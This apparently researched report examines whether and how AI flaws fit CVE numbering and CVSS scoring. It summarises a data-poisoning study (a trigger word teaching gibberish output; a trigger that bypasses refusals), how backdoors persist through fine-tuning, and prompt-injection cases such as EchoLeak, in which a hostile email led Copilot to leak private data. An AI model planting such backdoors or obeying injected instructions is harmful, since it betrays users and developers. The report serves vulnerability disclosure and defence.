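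NVIDIA's position is stronger on inputs that force a wrong answer. The T-shirt pattern defeated two named models, but a retrained model would probably have been vulnerable to some other pattern, and users gain little from a vulnerability ID they can never resolve. Still, the remedy isn't always in the application. CERT/CC considered adversarial training the best-tested defence, and it changes the model's weights.

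Models that perform a security task are a harder case for NVIDIA. CVE-2019-8760 concerned Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner's face. Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models", as Spring and colleagues noted. A face recogniser that admits the wrong person has failed at its intended function and broken a security property. Apple's customers could also install the improved version. NVIDIA could fairly reply that the CVE ID belonged to Apple's product, with the model as one component, but it would then be conceding that a CVE record can describe a flaw whose cause and fix are both in the model.

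### Poisoned training data

NVIDIA makes one exception, accepting that poisoned weights may deserve a CVE ID. If an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, the model may acquire a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. The poisoned weights are then a distinct file with a reproducible fault.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used four sizes of model, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of clean text was about 20 tokens per parameter,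 but some of the smaller models got half or double that. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered a rise of 50 enough to show a clear effect.

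The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. For the smallest, they made up 0.0035%, about twenty times the share, yet the attack was about as effective.

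The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model, so a developer running the usual checks would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

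Sabotaging a commercial chatbot may take more than publishing 250 web pages. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and an attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

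For a backdoor with a known trigger, the answer to both of NVIDIA's questions is yes. Such a backdoor also resembles the PyTorch flaw more closely than a jailbreak or a prompt injection does. The file does not change, anyone can reproduce the effect, and an outsider caused it without permission, as the Senate bill's definition requires. The main difference from the PyTorch flaw is that a backdoor is harder to find.

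NVIDIA would still prefer to handle many such cases through supply-chain security, such as checking where data came from and whether a file is authentic. These checks, if people ran them, would catch an attacker who replaced a supplier's weights with altered ones. Hugging Face has introduced signatures for models, but few developers use them and no standard check works across platforms, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). A signature would not help if the supplier had unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, because the signed file would be authentic and still contain the backdoor.

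### A poisoned model and its descendants

Developers often fine-tune someone else's open model instead of training their own, and a backdoor can pass from one to the other. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) traces evidence of this back to 2020. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a backdoor persisted after fine-tuning on entirely clean data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the attack worked only about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned for an unrelated task, sorting news articles, but the model sorted them almost as well as one fine-tuned from a clean model. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can strengthen a backdoor before release so that it better survives a developer's later training.

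Suppose a supplier publishes an open model called Base 1.0 without knowing that someone has poisoned its training data. Other developers have built on the model by the time a researcher finds the trigger. The results below are invented, except for Model B's, which follows the *MetaBackdoor* experiment.

| Model | How its developer made it | Effect of the trigger | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
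| Base 1.0 | Trained on poisoned web text | Works every time | The original supplier |
| Model A | Compressed Base 1.0 to run on a laptop | Works nearly every time | Model A's developer, once a clean base exists |
| Model B | Fine-tuned Base 1.0 to sort news | Works about 40% of the time | Model B's developer, by fine-tuning a clean base |
| Model C | Trained Base 1.0 further on a large clean dataset | Fails in 200 attempts | Model C's developer, if it needs repair |
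| Model D | Fine-tuned Model B | Nobody has tested it | Model D's developer, who may never have heard of Base 1.0 |

A CVE record for Base 1.0 is easy to write. Models A and B are also affected, but they have their own names and version numbers, so "Base 1.0 and earlier" would not lead their users to the record. Model C's status is uncertain because a trigger with a true success rate of 1.5% would still fail 200 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and that rate might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The CVE record format lets a CNA mark a product's status as "unknown", which would be accurate for Model D and arguably for Model C.

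Someone would first have to discover that these models are related. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* used Hugging Face's information about each model to trace its parents and children, and searched public code for the exact names of flagged models. Both searches could miss a copy if its developer renamed it and didn't mention its origin. Product documentation is unlikely to reveal the relationship either. *TAIBOM* (2025) compares two common formats for listing a product's components and finds that they can attach CVE IDs to software but don't connect them to the models that depend on it. Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, don't include CVE information.

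The counting rules could support one ID or several. The supplier could retrain Base 1.0 on clean data, but that would not repair Model B, whose developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base. If those are independent fixes, each model should get its own ID. But all the models inherited one fault from one source, much as many products can contain the same faulty library. That supports a single ID, which also seems more useful because a user of Model D who saw it would know which trigger to test. It would also follow the rule that a CNA in doubt should assign only one ID.

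Responsibility for repair is also more divided than in the PyTorch case, where one new version was enough for most users. The supplier can withdraw Base 1.0 and publish a clean replacement, but cannot control copies already downloaded. Each descendant's developer has to redo their work, and some will have lost the data, run out of money or moved to other projects. If the supplier was the attacker, there may be no clean base to return to.

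In the meantime, an application could block a known trigger phrase, the sort of protection NVIDIA favours. This would not work for every backdoor. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* was the input's length, and an application can't sensibly refuse all messages of a certain length.

The CNA would also have to decide whether to publish the trigger. The developers of Models C and D need it to test their models, but publishing it would let anyone attack the descendants that nobody has repaired. Coordinated disclosure would reach only the developers the CNA could identify, and a company that had downloaded Base 1.0 and fine-tuned it for internal use would not appear on any public list.

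## How the CVE Program changed its rules for cloud services and approached AI

The CVE Program has already adapted its rules once, for cloud services. For years it left out most flaws in these services because suppliers run them on their own computers, so customers had nothing to patch. New rules in 2024 covered serious cloud flaws and also mentioned AI by name. A working group then set out to clarify which AI flaws should get CVE IDs, but it has apparently not yet published its guidance.

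### Flaws that customers could not patch

People use CVE records largely to find out which software they need to update. A cloud provider that finds a flaw in its own service can fix it once for everyone, so it has no update to announce. Cloud providers therefore used to disclose flaws they had fixed only when customers had to act, according to Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024).

There is a reasonable case for that practice. In *Microsoft is beginning to add CVEs to address security flaws*, a vulnerability analyst imagines an online customer-management system whose supplier has instantly fixed a flaw for every client. A CVE ID would not help anyone fix the system, but a client might still want to check whether someone had read its data before the fix, and a company choosing between two suppliers might want to know how often each has had serious flaws.

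Meanwhile, Wiz, a cloud-security company, has maintained its own database of cloud vulnerabilities outside the CVE Program since 2022. By late 2024 the database held nearly 200 issues, the oldest from 2008, according to Kovacs, in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Researchers can compare an outside list like this with the CVE list, but its owner can't make a supplier disclose a flaw that only the supplier has found.

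### The 2024 rules and the cloud companies' response

A majority of the CVE Board had approved version 4.0 of the numbering rules by 25 April 2024, and CNAs had until 8 August to comply. Until then they worked under version 3.0, which had applied since March 2020, according to *CNA Rules*, a page on the vulnerability database VulDB. The revision took about two years and came into force 16 years after the earliest flaw in Wiz's database.

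Version 4.0 forbids CNAs to base an assignment decision solely on the type of technology, and gives cloud services as an example. It also recommends that a CNA disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE ID if the flaw could do significant harm *or* requires action or risk assessment by other people. Microsoft stressed the "or", because a serious flaw can now qualify even when customers have nothing to do. The analyst who questioned the change called this a requirement, but the rule uses "should", which in these rules means a recommendation. The CVE Program told CNAs they would still decide what "significant harm" means.

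In June 2024, before the new rules came into force, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE IDs for critical cloud flaws whether or not customers had to act, and gave CVE-2024-35260 as an example. It acknowledged that some customers would not want to spend time on records that required no action, so it added a column to its security update guide showing whether they needed to do anything. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy later that year, also for critical flaws only. Kovacs reports that Amazon Web Services also assigns CVE IDs to flaws in its cloud products, but doesn't say when it started.

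Microsoft said the new rules encouraged this greater openness, and also cited growing use of cloud services and its own security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. But the company was not just following rules that others had made. Lisa Olson, who wrote its announcement, is listed as a CVE Board member in minutes from October 2025. Google modelled its policy on Microsoft's, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for 11 December. Microsoft's announcement does not mention independent databases, so it is unclear whether Wiz's had any influence.

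The policy has lasted, but it leaves gaps. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for 2026 include CVE-2026-14934, a critical flaw that could have let one customer take over another's code repositories. Google fixed it without customers having to do anything. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* described flaws in its Looker Studio reporting service that allowed unauthorised access to data, including through a feature called Conversational Analytics. Google rated these flaws "high", one level below critical, but listed no CVE ID for them.

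The two companies also label these records in a way that could mislead. They use the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to show that customers don't need to act, but under the CVE rules it means only that every affected product exists solely as a hosted service. If a flaw in such a service exposed passwords, the record would have to carry the tag even though customers should change their passwords. A security team that ignored all tagged records could therefore miss that step.

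Without this change, EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers, might never have received a CVE ID. The change helps much less with other AI flaws, such as jailbreaks. The old practice excluded cloud flaws only because customers had no part in fixing them, and suppliers could usually find and fix the faulty code. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, and people disagree about whether it counts as a vulnerability.

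### What the numbering rules say about AI

The CVE Program's rules still forbid CNAs to use the type of technology as the "sole basis" for an assignment decision, and list artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples of such types. A CNA therefore cannot refuse to assign a CVE ID to a flaw merely because it is in an AI system. When the Program introduced the rule in 2024, it told CNAs that "nothing is automatically out of bounds".

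It can still refuse for other reasons. Anthropic said LayerX's attack was outside its threat model, and Google dismissed the hidden-text attack on Gemini as social engineering. Neither reason depends solely on the technology being AI, and neither does NVIDIA's argument that CVE IDs belong to the software around a model.

Some rules that don't mention AI may have more effect on these decisions. Under one of them, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule suits products such as malware scanners, which everyone expects to miss some attacks, but it also applies quite well to the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. The jailbreak Amazon reported would probably not get a CVE ID, although a bug that made the classifier crash and let every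 request through probably would.

Poisoned models are more likely to qualify as vulnerabilities. The rules allow CNAs to treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious, for example by adding a backdoor. That could cover a model like the hypothetical Base 1.0, whose training data an attacker had poisoned, if a CNA regards poisoning as a modification of the product.

The rules are less clear about how many IDs a model's descendants should get. Products that are vulnerable because they share code must share one ID, but if a CNA isn't sure whether they share the code, it should assign separate IDs. This conflicts with the more general advice to assign a single ID when it is unclear whether two issues can be fixed independently. The rules do not specify whether a model's weights count as code, and a fine-tuned model's weights may differ slightly from those of the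 original model.

A requirement added in August 2026 could affect AI developers that keep their reporting programmes confidential. Every CNA must now offer a way to request a CVE ID without terms that restrict the work needed to assign it and publish the record. A CNA that doesn't loses its right to decide first on the request. If a developer were a CNA and accepted jailbreak reports only under a non-disclosure agreement, a finder could take the request to another CNA with a suitable scope. But the finder would still need to show that the jailbreak was a vulnerability.

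The rules also require the CVE Program to consider updating them if people reach a consensus about a "vulnerability-like" issue. A CNA can therefore start a discussion that leads to a clearer rule by assigning an ID to an AI flaw that may not qualify for one. So far, much of that discussion has taken place in a working group.

### The AI Working Group's search for a boundary

The CVE Board was discussing a draft blog post on AI by 12 June 2024 (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2024, agenda). By 21 August the Program had published a first post and planned a series on which AI flaws were in scope and where people should take the others. According to that day's minutes, the second post was not ready and the AI Working Group needed the Board's help with it (CVE Program, 2024). The group was collecting examples from CNAs, including the CNAs of last resort, which handle flaws when no other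 CNA will assign them an ID. Those CNAs kept receiving the same types of question.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* from that autumn record the group's charter and the appointment of a chair. By December the group had 30 members, though attendance varied. One Board member thought guidance was urgently needed, because without it outside organisations might decide the scope of CVE IDs for AI and produce inconsistent results. The Senate bill, which had not yet lapsed, would have had NIST convene many such organisations to examine the same standards.

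The Board wanted the group's findings by its first meeting of 2025, on 8 January, but the group was still drafting a document for the Board to review. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record general support for a blog post explaining the group's findings. Members also wanted a more diverse group, meeting times that suited people in other countries, and early discussion with the wider community so that formal guidance would not surprise anyone.

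In a survey, the group's members were asked for their views on CVE assignment and for specific cases in which they would assign an ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The notes do not give the questions or the figures, and they need some caution because the Program used Microsoft's Copilot to write the first draft, which people then reviewed and edited. Still, the members had chosen to work on the problem, and most CNAs have probably thought about it less. The group was also still trying to define terms such as "model", "system", "architecture" and "parameters" for its guidance.

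Keller's *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, gives a second-hand account of the group's early conclusions. It reports that the group distinguished between two types of prompt injection. An attack that merely gets past a detection system generally should not get a CVE ID, but one that produces a more familiar security weakness, such as exposing personal data, can get one. EchoLeak would qualify on this view because it exposed private data. The distinction also fits the rule about imperfect detection.

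Suppliers do not seem to apply the distinction consistently. Keller cites seven recent ChatGPT issues that attackers might use to leak personal data as examples of flaws that typically get no CVE ID. He says this is because they involve the system's behaviour rather than a discrete defect that someone can patch. By the group's reported reasoning, the exposure of personal data could have been enough for an ID.

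### The draft playbook

On 1 October 2025, the working group presented the Board with a draft playbook to help organisations that release products with AI in them. The playbook focused on issues such as prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, like the one in PyTorch. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that day, the group told the Board that most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's view, but "most" allows for exceptions such as poisoned weights. The minutes do not record how the group counted issues or which cases it examined.

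The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. A weakness is a general type of mistake or condition, a vulnerability is an instance of it in a particular product, and an exploit is a means of using that vulnerability. The distinction is easy to apply to PyTorch but harder to apply to AI behaviour.

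| | PyTorch loading flaw | EchoLeak | Fable 5 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Rebuilding objects from untrusted data | A model cannot reliably separate instructions from data | Safeguards cannot recognise every harmful request |
| Vulnerability | Versions up to 2.5.1 could run an attacker's code with the protection on | Copilot could send private data out after processing a stranger's email | Disputed |
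| Exploit | A malicious model file | The email Aim wrote | The technique Amazon used |

A finder who reports a jailbreak often has a prompt that works but cannot identify the fault behind it. If CNAs treated each successful prompt as a vulnerability, someone could get a new ID by rewording an old prompt. If they treated every jailbreak as an example of one general weakness, no jailbreak would get an ID, even when the developer could fix it separately. The minutes record no decision on when a jailbreak should count as its own vulnerability.

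CISA and NIST, the two agencies that the Senate bill would have directed to adapt their systems for AI flaws, both have seats on the Board, but the attendance list marks none of their representatives as present that day, so neither agency was there to comment when the Board discussed the draft. One missed meeting is little evidence of how interested they were.

The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook since then. Outsiders therefore know its subjects and one general finding, but not the criteria a CNA would use to accept or reject a case. Board members had also supported adding case studies to the Program's website, and planned to discuss them at a workshop for CNAs later that month. More than 250 people took part in the workshop, but the summary that opens the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) does not include AI among the main topics.

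The Program's more visible recent work on AI concerns flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on that subject in July 2026 (CVE Program, 2026), and the Program has designed a pilot for AI companies that want to number the flaws their tools discover. This work is urgent because it affects how many reports people have to process every day, but it does not address whether a CNA should number a prompt injection.

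### Faster progress on weakness types

A separate working group deals with AI entries in the CWE. According to Cisco, anyone can propose a weakness through a GitHub repository. The group discusses whether it is within scope, and accepted proposals are written up in the CWE's standard format and published. Cisco is an interested source, because Robust Intelligence, a company it acquired, helps lead the group.

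The CWE group had results by July 2024, when the CVE group was just starting. CWE version 4.15, released that month, added CWE-1426, which covers failure to check AI-generated output properly. It revised CWE-1039, an older entry about recognition systems that cannot handle deliberately altered inputs, such as pictures that fool an image classifier. The release also added AI examples to entries for conventional weaknesses, including SQL injection and code injection.

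One of those additions may help explain why Microsoft first classified EchoLeak as command injection. The entry for command injection, CWE-77, now included an example in which an attacker manipulates a model's output to inject a command. Adding AI examples to old entries helps developers recognise a familiar mistake, but it also gives suppliers more than one plausible classification for the same flaw.

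The CWE group has an easier task in one respect, because it can describe a type of weakness without naming a product, finding a supplier or deciding whether a fix exists. The CVE group has to decide when a particular company's product has a vulnerability, and a company has more reason to object to a public record about its own product than to a new weakness type.

### A count of AI-related CVE records

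Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 to see whether the CVE Program was ready to capture AI flaws. He presented the study at a workshop on AI and security in October 2025. Because there were too many records to read closely by hand, he used language-model agents in an actor-critic pattern, in which one part of the system proposes an answer and another criticises it.

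The system sorted each record into one of three categories. "AI supply chain" covers traditional vulnerabilities in the software used to build and run AI, which presumably include the PyTorch flaw. "Adversarial AI" covers attacks aimed at the AI itself, and the system matched these records to the types of attack in NIST's 2025 taxonomy. The third category covers records unrelated to AI.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
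|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| Both AI categories | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The numbers in the last column are approximate because they were calculated from rounded percentages. Even so, the CVE list contains hundreds of records that the system classified as attacks on AI, and Maugeri found more effort to disclose such flaws from 2024 onwards. The new rules also date from 2024, but they may not have caused the increase, because companies were releasing many more products built on language models at the same time.

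The smaller category is especially sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly labelled one in every 400 of the roughly 126,000 unrelated records as adversarial AI, it would produce about 315 false results, nearly half of the 670. That rate is an illustration, not an estimate of the system's accuracy. The classifier probably also misses some adversarial AI records, because a record as sparse as EchoLeak's contains little information about the type of attack.

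Maugeri recognised the problem of sparse descriptions and recommended that future studies use full advisories and related weakness entries as well as the CVE records, along with more advanced language models. He also found that some types of attack in NIST's taxonomy rarely appeared in the records, and called for more research and more detailed reporting on them.

The study gives only limited evidence about whether the standards fit AI flaws. Conventional bugs in AI software outnumber adversarial flaws by about two to one, which is consistent with the working group's finding that most issues arise outside the model. But the same ratio could result if CNAs readily assigned CVE IDs to coding bugs and often refused them for flaws in model behaviour. A type of attack missing from the data might be rare, or researchers might publish it in an academic paper without requesting a CVE ID.

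CVE records cannot be used to tell these explanations apart, because a flaw that never received an ID has no record. The attack on Claude Desktop Extensions that Anthropic declined to fix would be missing unless another CNA had assigned it an ID. A jailbreak would also be missing if the developer fixed it privately, or if the finder reported it to a company and heard nothing more.

A review could get better evidence by starting with reports of AI flaws instead of CVE records. Reviewers could sample publicly described flaws, ask the finders whether they requested an ID, and record the reason for each refusal. For cloud services, Wiz's database could have supplied such a sample before the 2024 rule change. The sample would still miss flaws that finders had agreed to keep secret, and reviewers would need developers' help to count those.

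## Severity scores for medical devices and for AI

Once a flaw has a CVE ID, security teams often use its severity score to decide how soon to deal with it. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, Microsoft gave EchoLeak, the email attack on its Copilot assistant, a score of 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"). NIST's analysts gave it 7.5 ("high"). Both scores follow from the published formula, so the scorers disagreed about the inputs.

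### How Microsoft arrived at 9.3

A scorer answers eight questions to get a base score, which describes the qualities of a flaw that don't change over time or between users. FIRST's specification assigns a number to each of seven answers, and the eighth, on scope, determines which version of the formula applies. Microsoft's answers appear in the vector, a line of abbreviations that GCVE reproduces with the record.

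| Question | Microsoft's answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: from where can the attacker reach the flaw? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity: does success depend on special conditions? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required: does the attacker need an account? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction: must someone else take part? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope: can the damage reach a component under a different authority? | Changed | Selects the formula |
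| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of availability | None | 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the steps. The scorer combines the three losses as 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0), which is 0.6568. When the scope has changed, the impact subscore is 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵, or about 4.72. The exploitability subscore is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The subscores add up to 8.60, and multiplying by 1.08 for the changed scope gives 9.293. The formula rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 9.3.

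If Microsoft had rated the attack's complexity high, the complexity value would have been 0.44 instead of 0.77, lowering exploitability to 2.22 and the score to 7.5. NIST's analysts also got 7.5, but they agreed with Microsoft that complexity was low and judged that the scope had not changed and that there was no loss of integrity. The simpler formula for unchanged scope then gives 6.42 × 0.56 + 3.89, which rounds up to 7.5. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which judgments produced it.

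Microsoft and NIST both scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction, although the attack works only if an employee asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the hostile email. They could have counted the employee's question as interaction, which would have reduced Microsoft's score to 8.2.

Measuring the flaw more carefully cannot show which score is right. NIST (2022) evaluated the base equations and concluded that they represent the expert opinion of the CVSS maintainers, because there has been no ground truth to base them on.

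### Attacks that work only some of the time

Suppose one malicious email makes an AI assistant leak data in 5% of attempts and another does so in 80%. None of the eight questions is about this success rate. Attack vector, privileges and user interaction concern the attacker's position and the help they need, while scope and the three losses concern what happens after an attack succeeds. Only attack complexity could reflect the rate, but it has just two possible answers and no numerical threshold between them. One scorer could call the 5% attack complex and the 80% attack simple. Another could reasonably call both simple, because each takes one email and no special skill, and would then give them the same score.

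As with jailbreaks, a low success rate matters less if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the email that works 5% of the time needs 90 attempts for a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the one that works 80% of the time needs three. Sending 90 emails to different employees costs almost nothing, but 90 attempts at a bank transfer would probably set off an alarm. A useful report would therefore give the number of successes, the number of attempts, and each attempt's cost and risk of detection.

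The CVSS base score already includes four answers about how easily an attack can succeed, so a success rate could arguably belong there too, even though version 3.1 stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk, as INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* explains. Leaving out the rate matters little for most conventional bugs but more for AI flaws, which behave probabilistically. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that this behaviour makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

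Version 4.0 partly records unreliability. It separates attack complexity, which now concerns the defences an attacker must get round, from a new metric called attack requirements. A scorer marks requirements as "present" if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control, including cases where the attacker may have to try several times against one target. This would distinguish a prompt injection that sometimes fails from one that always works. But the 5% email and the 80% email may both need more than one attempt, so both could still be marked "present".

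Other changes in version 4.0 would help with scoring EchoLeak. User interaction now has a middle value, "passive", for a victim who does something ordinary, such as asking Copilot a question. Version 4.0 also replaces the question about scope, on which Microsoft and NIST disagreed, with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and damage to other systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, uses worst-case values for threats and the user's environment until someone supplies better information. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record still contains only version 3.1 scores.

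### The guide for medical devices

Specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long argued that CVSS scores could mislead because they left out factors specific to those fields, SecurityWeek reported when FIRST released version 3.1. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects medical device manufacturers to assess how severe a vulnerability is, and has pointed to CVSS as one way to do it. But FIRST had developed CVSS for business computer systems, and nothing in it led scorers to consider whether a patient could be hurt.

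The FDA hired MITRE to write a guide, *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019). Coley and Chase worked with a group that included the FDA, device manufacturers, hospitals and other care providers, and experts in security and safety. MITRE also released a draft for comment, and participants discussed it at a two-day public workshop, according to RAPS's *FDA-tasked Mitre Forges Ahead with Cyber Vulnerability Scoring System Tailored to Devices*.

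The guide keeps the CVSS formula but breaks each of its questions into smaller ones. For confidentiality, integrity and availability, the scorer considers different kinds of data and function separately, including patients' personal details, diagnosis and monitoring, and treatment. For example, the loss of integrity is high if an attacker could change data in a way that alters, prevents or significantly delays treatment. If the scorer doesn't know an answer, the guide requires the value that gives the highest score.

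A flaw in an infusion pump might let an attacker change the dose over a network without an account. A scorer used to office computers might see only one altered setting and rate the loss of integrity as low, which gives a score of 5.3 if nothing else is affected. Under the guide the loss is high, and the score rises to 7.5. The formula still does not include harm to the patient. The guide separately marks answers that suggest a "potential impact to patient safety", and the manufacturer may then need to do a hazard analysis to decide whether it must report the problem to the FDA.

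### What the pilots found

FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* describes pilots with four unnamed manufacturers, who scored seven real and seven theoretical vulnerabilities. The summary compares scores for six flaws before and after the guide was used. Three kept the same rating. Two fell because the scorers changed their minds about scope. The sixth rose from 5.3 to 8.0 because the manufacturer's team had originally considered only the outside researcher's claims and missed effects that only the team knew about.

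The pilots also produced some of the best evidence on whether scorers agree. As a baseline, MITRE compared the NVD's answers for medical-device flaws with those of ICS-CERT, a government team that issued advisories on such equipment. About 37% of the vectors were identical, and about 40% differed in two or more answers. The two bodies agreed on user interaction 95% of the time and on confidentiality 66%.

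Pairs of teams from the same manufacturer used the guide to score three flaws independently. The two teams in each pair reached the same rating, and the FDA says their answers differed in one place. (For one flaw, its table shows identical answers but scores of 7.5 and 8.3, probably because the answer on scope is misprinted.) This is encouraging but weak evidence, because colleagues who know the same product should agree more often than two outside bodies, with or without a guide. Also, no pair of teams appears to have scored the same flaws without the guide for comparison.

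The FDA called the data "relatively 'thin'" but decided that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. It qualified the guide as a medical device development tool on 20 October 2020, according to MITRE. The qualification covers scoring vulnerabilities disclosed after a device is on the market, and the FDA wants the full vector published with every score. The FDA advised against relying on the guide for attacks that chain several vulnerabilities or for applications to sell a new device. Manufacturers had already begun to use it in such applications.

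Members of the medical-device community have also built spreadsheet and web calculators for the guide, which MITRE lists, and one manufacturer in the pilots started using it in security papers for its customers. It is unclear how many published scores rely on the guide. The guide is also behind the standard, because the FDA qualified it for version 3.0 when version 3.1 was already out, and FIRST has since published version 4.0.

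### Whether a guide would be enough for AI

A similar guide could help with scoring attacks like EchoLeak. It could specify whether company files that Copilot retrieves count as part of Copilot and whether a misleading answer counts as a loss of integrity, the two points on which Microsoft and NIST disagreed. It could also settle whether such attacks require user interaction. The medical guide's test is whether the attacker must depend on another person to act or otherwise interact with the system, and EchoLeak would meet that test.

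FIRST wouldn't have to change the base standard, because version 3.1 introduced a method for adding a sector's own metrics while keeping the official ones. An AI guide could use it to require a success rate alongside the vector. Writing good instructions would still be difficult. Coley and Chase count complexity as low if the attacker can make repeated attempts with minimal effort, and as high if the attack needs repeated steps that each have a low or unpredictable chance of success. The email with a 5% success rate fits both descriptions. Their working group also had trouble discussing scope, so more guidance may not produce agreement on it.

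Jailbreaks pose a more basic problem. The medical guide works because a patient comes to harm when someone reads, changes or blocks something on the device. A jailbreak may do none of these things to the chatbot. If the scorer answers "none" for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the formula gives zero, however easy the jailbreak and however dangerous the model's answer. The scorer could count the change in the model's behaviour as a loss of integrity, but the score would still not depend on whether the model had produced a recipe for poison or a rude joke.

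CVSS version 4.0 can record a danger to human safety from accidents and attacks involving the scored system, but counting a poisoning that someone carries out weeks after a jailbreak would be a stretch. A scale written for jailbreaks, like the one Anthropic is drafting with other companies, seems better than a guide to CVSS.

AI developers also have less reason than device makers to adopt a guide. The FDA paid for the medical one, took part in writing it and regulates the companies that use it. No US agency has a comparable role for AI.

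### OWASP's formula

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The scorer starts with a CVSS version 4.0 score, *B*, and rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include its autonomy, its access to tools, its memory and how unpredictable it is. If the ratings add up to *F*, the result is:

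AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*] × *M*

*T* is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. *M* is 1 if protections are weak or absent and falls to 0.67 if they are strong. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional.

The formula's reasoning is sound, because a flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts alone and has access to many systems than in a program that only displays text. OWASP also usefully advises restricting the agent, instead of concentrating on the flaw, when the agent's features account for most of the score.

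The adjusted scores are less useful than the original CVSS scores for deciding what to fix first, because they differentiate less between problems. In OWASP's ten examples, the CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the adjustment, seven are critical and three are high.

The formula also omits the success rate. OWASP writes that unpredictable agents require assessors to think about probability, but the formula's only related input is a rating of how much the agent's behaviour varies, and more variation always raises the score. The email that succeeds 5% of the time and the one that succeeds 80% of the time would therefore get the same score on the same agent, unless the CVSS answers differed. An agent that obeyed hostile emails unpredictably would also score higher than an otherwise identical one that obeyed them every time.

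### Microsoft's classes, and the two scales compared

Microsoft (2023) announced severity classes for AI flaws, which it assigns without a formula. A prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from the user. It is "important", one level lower, if the user has to act, for example by clicking. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft treats the result as a content issue and assesses it separately from security issues.

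Microsoft's classes put extraction of a system prompt out of scope, which is consistent with the company's refusal of part of John Russell's report on Copilot. Under the same classes, a poisoned model is a critical flaw if its decisions or content affect other users, and a low-severity one if they affect only the attacker. Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, so its staff may take success rates into account, but the classes don't include a method for doing so.

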